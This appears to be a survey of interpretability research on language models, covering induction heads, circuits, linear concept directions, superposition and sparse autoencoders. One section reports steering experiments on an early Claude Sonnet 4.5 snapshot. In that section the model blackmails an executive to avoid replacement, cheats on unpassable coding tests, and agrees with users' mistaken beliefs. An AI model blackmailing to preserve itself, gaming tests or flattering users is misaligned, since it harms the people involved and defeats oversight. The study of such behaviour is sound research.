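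Some induction heads may develop into function-vector heads. In seven models with saved training snapshots, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The heads that changed may instead perform both jobs, with their induction scores falling because they attend to more things. Removing induction heads during training would test whether function-vector heads need them to form.

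### Copying a word's meaning

Translation is difficult to explain as token-by-token copying, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words. They call these concept induction heads, and call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues used multi-token words such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They repeated a passage of random tokens that ended in such a word, and recorded each head's output just before the word's second appearance. They then patched this output into a prompt where the word had not appeared before, and checked whether this made "ax" more likely to follow "w". A head that copied only the next token would affect the probability of "w" but not that of "ax". The heads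 that passed this test tended to attend to the last token of the earlier word, where models often gather information about the whole word.

In Llama-2-7B, removing concept induction heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but not verbatim copying. When token induction heads were removed instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still do those other tasks mostly as well as before. It could copy English words after either ablation, because either kind of head was enough. When researchers removed 32 token induction heads and asked for an exact copy of a passage, the model paraphrased it. Llama-3-8B, given a Python loop, rewrote it in a more compact form with the same meaning.

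Feucht and colleagues took the output of concept induction heads from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and patched it into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. The model can therefore use largely different heads to carry the word's meaning and the output language.

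The separation is incomplete. In both Llama models, the strongest concept induction head was also the strongest function-vector head. Removing token induction heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B, and the difference between translation and verbatim copying was weaker for single-token words.

### Choosing between earlier continuations

When the answer is in the prompt, the last token may not be enough to identify it. Suppose a text describes the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and then continues "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An attention head that attends equally to each token that came right after an earlier "San" would not favor "Antonio" over "Francisco".

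*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested in-context learning with random tokens arranged in repeating chunks. With the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", for example, the token after "c" depends on which chunk it is in. The researchers also combined the chunks into longer patterns. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the continuation from the right chunk, while those in earlier layers did not. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance.

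The later heads depend on other heads that bring information forward from preceding tokens. When Saanum and colleagues removed one of these in the 1.5-billion-weight model, the next layer's induction head still attended to tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the prompt, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right chunk. On 32 ordinary-language prompts like the one about San Antonio, the adaptive heads also favoured the correct continuation. D'Angelo and colleagues described this kind of matching on longer contexts in small circuits, and these results extend it to pretrained language models. The circuit still copies a token from the prompt, however, and Saanum and colleagues leave open whether it could infer abstract relations.

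### Rules that apply to any tokens

A variable here is a placeholder that different words can fill. The rule "repeat the first item" works for any items, so a system that follows it must represent an item's role separately from its identity. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied two such rules in Llama3-70B. Each prompt had two complete examples of the pattern ABA or ABB, and a third for the model to finish. The model was right 95% of the time, although the tokens were random and so had no useful associations.

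Take the examples "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", followed by "key map". Yang and colleagues propose that the model reaches "key" in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the last item of each example to its match. They pass on the match's position in the example, so the second "cat" gets a mark that means "same as the first item".
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to these marked items, and predict that the next item will have the same role.
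3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the item with that role in the unfinished example and copy it, giving "key".

The causal test used a second prompt with the other rule, ABB: "dog cat cat", "pen sun sun", "map key". Its correct answer is also "key". If the heads carried only the identity of tokens, patching their output from this prompt into the original would leave the answer unchanged. If they carried roles, the model would apply the ABB rule to the original prompt and continue "key map" with "map", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. Patching the abstraction heads and the symbolic induction heads moved the output towards "map". Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. In a control that ablated low-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability reached zero only after nearly all the heads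 in the model were ablated.

This is good evidence that the model computes with roles, because simple copying or association would not produce the answer "map". But the roles are not fully abstract, since the outputs of the first two types of head still contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

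Symbolic induction scores correlated strongly with function-vector scores (r = 0.82) but hardly at all with ordinary induction scores (r = 0.13). Yang and colleagues conclude that function-vector heads and symbolic induction heads are essentially the same. However, they measured both scores on the ABA and ABB rules, so the correlation does not show that function vectors for translation or capital cities also come from induction over variables.

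### The indirect-object circuit

An earlier study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), shows how induction heads can form part of a larger algorithm. It examined how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. A model can solve this task by finding the names, discarding any that appear twice, and outputting the one that remains.

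Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to another along chosen routes. They found 26 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. The main steps are:

- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has appeared before, and where.
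- At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) read this information and change the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John".
- The name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Induction heads provide another way to detect the repeated name. At the second "John", they attend to "went", the token after the first "John". The circuit uses their output as a signal that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to its first position, rather than to predict "went". A head's score on random tokens can therefore identify it as an induction head, but can't show what later layers will use it for.

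The remaining classes of heads made the circuit harder to understand. Negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Backup name-mover heads start copying the answer only if researchers remove the regular name-mover heads. Wang and colleagues also left out the MLP layers. The model could still do the task without any one of these layers except the first, but it failed when all the later ones were removed together.

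The circuit failed the hardest tests of whether it included every component that the model uses. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, a 2024 study of automatic methods for finding circuits, points out that a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still omit parts that contribute to it. It adds that circuits found by hand may be an unreliable standard for judging other circuits.

### Whether the same circuit works on other versions of a task

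If a circuit implements a general rule over variables, it should still work when the sentence takes another form. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of each task, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences or replacing names with letters. For each version, an automatic method selected the 5% of connections that mattered most as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on another version of the same task.

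Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, only 43 transferred in both directions. Another 86 transferred one way, and seven did not transfer at all. One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two share some parts. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred both ways. Rai and colleagues did not test the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand, but their results make it unlikely that one circuit explains the whole task.

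A high score on the original task can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the model with everything overwritten. When they mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, the method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had mostly combined parts of two different mechanisms.

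The idea of variables also has limits on the box questions. A program that stored each object under its box's label could use the same steps wherever the box came in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, an assistant model, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits transferred steadily less well as the positions moved further apart. By contrast, circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of versions of the repeated-sequence task. The evidence for operations on variables is therefore strongest when the words change but the layout stays the same.

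## Concepts as directions in activation space

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. For example, adding a function vector to the residual stream can make GPT-J answer with an antonym even when the prompt includes no request for one. Researchers can change many other properties of a model's output in the same way, including its language, its sentiment and whether it refuses a request.

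### From word analogies to the hypothesis

The idea is older than the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". A single vector v therefore led from the male word to the female word in both pairs:

queen ≈ king + v and woman ≈ man + v.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of static word embeddings, had 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this kind but less than 30% on a larger benchmark.

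A transformer's activation at a token, unlike a static embedding, depends on all the text before it, so a direction can represent something that no single word expresses, such as whether a statement is true. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularised this form of the hypothesis in a paper on superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term that year and 447 in 2025.

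### Finding, reading and changing a concept

Suppose researchers want the direction for positive sentiment in a toy model whose activations have three coordinates. They run the model on many positive and many negative reviews and average the activations within each group. If the averages are (4, 5, 3) and (1, 1, 3), the difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The general recipe is the difference of means,

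v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept.

Researchers read the concept off a new activation h by taking the dot product v · h. For h = (1, 2, 5), this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 2.2. They ablate the direction by subtracting 2.2v, which brings the reading to zero. Subtracting twice as much, 4.4v, gives (−1.64, −1.52, 5) and reverses the reading to −2.2. The third coordinate stays at 5, so neither edit changes anything the model stores there.

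An edit along v can also change the readings of other concepts, depending on the angles between their directions and v. For a concept along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to v, the reading is −0.4 both before and after the reversal. The direction (1, 0, 0) is not perpendicular to v, so the reading for a concept along it changes from 1 to −1.64.

### The strong, weak and causal versions

The strong version of the hypothesis is that all the concepts a model uses are directions, and the weak version is that some of them are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and there are several. For instance, some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the concepts they meant.

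Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, developed a causal version. They define a concept by what changes when it alone takes a different value. Switching the gender of "king" gives "queen", and switching its language to French gives "roi". They distinguish three tests of whether a concept has a linear representation:

- Subspace: all such pairs of words differ along the same direction.
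- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept's value.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes this concept and leaves others alone.

The tests are closely related in a model's final layer. There, the context gives a vector λ, each word y has an output vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to e^(λ · γ(y)). Dividing the probabilities of two words and taking the logarithm gives

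ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If γ(queen) − γ(king) lies along a gender direction that all such pairs share, the component of λ along that direction determines the odds of "queen" over "king". A concept that passes the subspace test therefore also passes the measurement test.

Adding a vector u to λ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by u · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). To change gender without changing capitalisation, u must also be perpendicular to γ(King) − γ(king). The gender direction may not be perpendicular to that difference, so the best vector for steering can differ from the best one for reading.

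Training does not determine the angles between concept directions. If we doubled the first coordinate of every output vector and halved the first coordinate of every context vector, their dot products and the model's predictions would stay the same, but the angles between concept directions would change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object. After this rescaling, a steering vector for the contexts would need its first coordinate halved, while a probe would need its first coordinate doubled to give the same readings. Treating them as one "concept direction" assumes a particular way of measuring angles and lengths, which most studies do not state.

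Park and colleagues propose measuring angles with a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. If C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary, their version replaces u · w with uᵀC⁻¹w. Multiplying a concept's reading direction by C⁻¹ then gives its steering direction. The derivation assumes that knowing one property of a randomly chosen word, such as its language, does little to help predict another, such as its gender. The derivation also allows a family of inner products, and they had no principle for preferring the one they used.

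"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" applied three tests to 27 concepts in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The concepts included verb forms, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between matched words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The direction from French to Spanish, computed from pairs of words, also separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. The last test added a concept's direction to the model's activations as it processed unfinished sentences such as "Long live the". Adding the gender direction raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change that of "King" relative to "king". At the highest strength, "queen" was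 the most likely next word and "king" was no longer in the top five.

Park and colleagues also reported that most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016, which puts the angle within a degree of a right angle. Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that rescaling by the covariance can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts cannot vary independently. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* says that the reported geometry appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

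The objection does not undermine the other results. The subspace test already used random word pairs as its control, and near-perpendicularity alone would not make "queen" replace "king". The theory covers only the final layer, but most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

### What a testable claim must specify

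The claim that language models represent gender linearly is too vague to test. Park and colleagues studied gender through pairs like "king" and "queen", while a study of Claude 3 Sonnet examined gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". These may be different features, and a result for one model or layer may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that such claims can be tested only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset.

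They add that it should specify whether the model uses the feature or researchers can only read it linearly from the activations, to within an error fixed in advance.

A direction's accuracy in identifying a concept can differ from its causal effect on the model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how four models represent relations such as a city belonging to a country. They fitted directions on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, for example, and tested them on Asia and Africa. Accuracy measured how often the directions identified the right parent concept. For the causal score, they edited the activation at a word like "Paris" in "Paris is part of", subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany. An edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

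In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged 0.75 across five subject areas, and edits succeeded 56% of the time. Edits using random vectors of the same length succeeded 0.14% of the time, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, not only its size. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right group for a plant or animal with an accuracy of 0.80, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time. Either the model makes little use of the information in this form, or the method found directions that correlate with the ones the model uses.

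### Sentiment and truth

Sentiment is one of the better-supported cases. Tigges and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights, process movie reviews. They found a linear representation of sentiment that influenced the models' outputs and responded to context such as negation. Turner and colleagues shifted outputs from negative to positive by steering four other models, the largest with about 8 billion weights. Lee and colleagues note that probing and steering for sentiment both work best in the middle layers and become less effective towards the end of the network.

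Truth is harder to isolate, because true and false statements tend to differ in other ways. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that a simple linear probe could consistently separate true from false statements across diverse topics and datasets. The same year, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two earlier probing methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that both methods failed to generalise in basic ways, such as to negated statements.

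Negation is a demanding test because it reverses the truth of a sentence while keeping almost all its words. A probe that had learned only whether "Paris" and "France" go together would correctly accept "Paris is in France", but would also accept "Paris is not in France". Success across topics does not rule this out if every statement is affirmative. The truth direction that Du and colleagues found stayed much the same between a base model and its assistant version, which suggests that training on text prediction produces it, though exactly what it tracks remains uncertain.

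### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed case in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They looked for directions corresponding to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model made by Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

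The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, the researchers varied only the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking Tylenol. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. In another test, early layers gave similar readings for someone "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version had dropped to near zero. The readings followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage, so they moved from one character's emotion to another's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction that tracked the assistant's emotional state throughout a conversation.

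Researchers tested whether emotion vectors influence a model's choices, using 64 activities such as formatting data or helping to defraud the elderly. They asked the model to choose between every pair of activities and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector closely matched the correlation between that vector's activation and the Elo scores (r = 0.85).

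Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often it resorted to blackmail. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector was 5% as long as a typical residual stream vector.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
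| Towards "desperate", strength 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "desperate", strength 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards "calm", strength 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from "calm", strength 0.05 | 66% |

These figures are for an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

Steering had a similar effect on seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. Changing the steering strength along the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of emotion in its text, so the vector can cause cheating without first making the model write desperate-sounding words.

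The vectors did not act as a simple scale from good to bad behaviour. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. A small amount of "angry" increased it, but a large amount led the model to expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. The "loving" vector made the model more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs.

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the possibility that the vectors represent situations rather than emotions, and line up with emotion words because people describe situations in emotional language. The "desperate" vector might then represent a threat with few ways out. Steering can't easily distinguish these readings, because adding either representation should make drastic action more likely. The Tylenol result is also consistent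 with both.

The evidence from stories has a simpler alternative explanation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averaged static word embeddings can identify the emotion in such stories, even when the topic is new and the story never names the emotion. This finding weakens the evidence from reading the vectors but does not explain the steering results.

The vectors appear to come largely from text prediction. When the researchers applied them to the base model, the readings correlated with the assistant's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The further training that turned the base model into the assistant mostly changed how strongly each vector was active, raising "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowering "playful" and "enthusiastic".

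### Directions that fail to transfer

A direction that works on the data used to find it may fail on other data. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes, the first of which is a misleading correlation in the data. If most of the harmful requests in a dataset use role-play and most of the harmless ones are direct questions, the difference between their mean activations will partly be a direction for role-play. It will then misclassify harmless role-play and direct requests for something dangerous.

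The other cause is that the model may encode the same concept differently in different contexts. Methods that search for one direction that works everywhere can deal with the misleading correlation, but here they would discard part of the concept. Karlekar and colleagues instead fit a shared direction w₀ and, for each context z, a correction w_z perpendicular to it. The model's activation h then gives the score

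w₀ · h + w_z · h + b,

where b is a constant. When the context is unknown, they use the shared direction alone.

They tested this on singular and plural subjects, harmful requests and toxic statements in four models. The context strongly predicted the label in training, and they weakened, removed or reversed that relationship at test time. Their method read the concepts more accurately than ordinary directions did, and the shared direction also worked in contexts and datasets absent from training. The context-specific parts could improve steering too, which suggests that misleading correlations were not the only problem. A single "toxicity direction" may therefore be an average of several related ones.

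Further training can also move a direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual ones. In each version of the model, a single direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. The old and new directions had an average cosine of about 0.45, or an angle of roughly 63 degrees. That is much closer than chance in a space of 1,024 dimensions, but far enough apart that an old direction may no longer work. It is less clear what the direction represents, because a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 96% accuracy on the same questions.

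### Why researchers insist on linearity

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with using more flexible tools to find concepts that may not be straight lines. The paper studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm, such as which name occurs twice in a sentence, and fit a map that translates the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold that variable. They replace those coordinates with their values from another input, translate back and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the intervention counts as a success.

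Nearly all such studies use linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which lets a sufficiently flexible map identify the input from its activation. The map can then compute the variable itself and choose a replacement activation that produces the required output, so the computation that researchers meant to find in the network happens in the map.

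Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice. They used the indirect-object task, for which Wang and colleagues had found a circuit in GPT-2 small. With flexible maps, interventions succeeded 100% of the time even in language models with random weights, which have no such circuit. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map may still provide information about the model.

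A linear map can compute much less on its own than a nonlinear one, so a successful linear probe or intervention is more informative about the model. This is a reason to start with linear methods, but it doesn't show that models store everything linearly. Researchers may miss nonlinear representations if they allow only linear maps, but they can find whatever they look for if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

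### Who bit whom

Some versions of the hypothesis treat an activation as a plain sum of concept vectors. This cannot work for whole sentences, because the order of a sum makes no difference. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would both become

dog + bites + man.

A model could keep the roles distinct by giving "dog as subject" and "dog as object" separate, unrelated directions, but it would then need a direction for every combination of word and grammatical role, and nothing would show that both directions represent dogs.

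*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes that models combine fillers (the words) with roles (their positions in the structure). Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a table of numbers, written f ⊗ r, and the sum of these tables represents the sentence.

For a small example that leaves out the verb, let dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). With fillers as rows and roles as columns, the two sentences become

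| | "Dog bites man": subject | "Dog bites man": object | "Man bites dog": subject | "Man bites dog": object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| man | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying a sentence's table by the subject vector picks out the subject column, which is (1, 0), or "dog", for one sentence and (0, 1), or "man", for the other. The two sentences have different tables, although both use the same four vectors.

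The proposal mostly extends the linear hypothesis rather than contradicting it. A linear probe can still recover the subject, and replacing one subject with another still shifts the sum by the same amount whatever the other words are. Analogies like the one between king and queen therefore also follow from the filler-role structure.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this filler-role structure to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' internal states with the approximation, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. They also approximated the activations of three language models, with 8 to 20 billion weights, at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The fit explained more than 60% of the variance in each model.

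The language-model result is more limited than the one for small networks. All the sentences had the same form, the researchers supplied the roles themselves, and a good fit does not show that the model uses the structure. The ABA and ABB experiments of Yang and colleagues provide causal evidence of such use, since patching information about an item's role changed which token Llama3-70B predicted. But those experiments involved positions in short patterns, and it remains to be shown that models track who bit whom in the same way.

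## Neurons, superposition and sparse features

The same computation can look simple or complicated depending on which units researchers choose for a circuit diagram. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model stores "plural" along the direction (1, 1) and "past tense" along (1, −1). If the diagram uses neurons as its units, both neurons take part in both concepts, and any later component that uses either concept connects to both neurons. A diagram that uses directions instead shows each concept as a single unit with its own connections.

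The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads. In the MLP layers, the obvious unit to study is the neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Connections between such neurons are hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five concepts, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts.

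For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. If that is right, neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers must first find the directions the model uses. In late 2026 several groups challenged this view.

### Why nearly perpendicular directions can be enough

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all exactly perpendicular. A model that stores more concepts than that must let some directions overlap, so reading one concept also picks up a little of the others. This error is called interference. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model in 2022 to find out when the extra storage is worth the error. The toy network squeezes a list x of concept strengths into a shorter list h = Wx, then tries to rebuild the original as

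x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important concepts.

With five concepts and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important concepts, in perpendicular directions, when the concepts were usually present together. When each concept was rare, it represented all five, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon.

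Rarity matters because concepts that are present together can interfere with each other. If one concept is present with strength 1, the dot products are 1 for that concept, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and turning negative numbers into zero leaves 0.69 for the right concept and zero for the others. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are present together, each has a dot product of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which becomes zero after the same steps. The absent concept between them has a dot product of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which becomes 0.31, so the network loses both present concepts and outputs the absent one.

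If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more of the five are present together in 81% of cases. If each is present 1% of the time, this happens in only 0.1% of cases, so the network can represent three extra concepts with almost no interference. Real models have thousands of dimensions and much smaller overlaps, but a passage of text also expresses many concepts at once.

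### Storing a concept and reading it

How many concepts fit depends on how the model has to read them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), the linear representation hypothesis splits into two claims. The storage claim is that the activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

The reading claim is that each concept i has a linear probe bᵢ whose dot product with h comes within a small error ε of the true strength zᵢ. Substituting the sum for h gives

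bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ).

If bᵢ · aᵢ = 1, the left-hand part of the sum is the correct answer and the rest is interference. If at most k concepts are present at once, each with strength between −1 and 1, the interference stays below ε as long as every overlap |bᵢ · aⱼ| with j ≠ i is smaller than ε/k. Among m random directions, a typical overlap is about 1/√d, and the largest is about √(log m) times that. So for a fixed ε, random directions keep the interference below ε once d is on the order of k² log m.

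Nonlinear reading can work with fewer dimensions. One method is to find the list of strengths with the smallest total size that would have produced the activation, and classical results show that d of the order of k log(m/k) is then enough. Garg and colleagues proved that linear reading needs more, at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). Going from 10 concepts at once to 20 therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear reading, but multiplies those needed for linear reading by three or four.

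The proof shows that if d is too small, some probe overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k storage directions. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so a text containing those k concepts shifts the reading by more than ε. Adding a constant and a nonlinear function makes the probe resemble an MLP neuron but does not significantly increase the number of concepts. The limit therefore also applies to what a neuron in the next layer can detect in one step.

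Even with linear reading, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Large-scale superposition is therefore possible in principle, but the theorem does not show that trained models use it.

The result also shows that a concept's storage direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' probes, but not, as is often assumed, to their storage directions. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while (0, 1) does the reverse. A small angle between two concept directions therefore does not prove that the model confuses the concepts.

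### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It learns a large set of directions, usually called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. For an activation x, it computes the feature strengths f and the reconstruction x̂ as

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre,

where the columns of W_dec are the learned directions and the b terms are learned constants. In the original form, training minimises

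‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first part penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises the total strength of the features, with λ setting the balance between them. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the second penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller. For example, the activation (3, 4) is 3 units along one axis plus 4 along the other, a total strength of 7. If the set also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), a strength of 5 along that direction alone gives the same activation. Both reconstructions are exact, so the second has the lower loss. Over many activations, the penalty favours directions that often appear by themselves.

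Early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The median neuron in the same model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed this feature at a high value, the model's replies mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and described the model itself as the bridge.

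Features of this kind are still hard to use in circuit analysis. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit traced through an MLP layer becomes intractably large. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the layer's output from its input, using a wider hidden layer in which few units are active at a time. Researchers can then trace connections between features without going through the original neurons, but they are studying the transcoder instead of the original layer.

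### What the learned features failed to do

Replacing part of a model with an approximation makes its predictions worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into the residual stream made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which may worsen predictions further. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting loss into compute is difficult and that nobody knew how to evaluate these tools properly, but that they could be useful despite the error.

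A more basic doubt is whether the features come from the model at all. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automatic pipeline described each feature and tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The random models scored about as well as trained ones in many settings, and the usual reconstruction measures were similar too.

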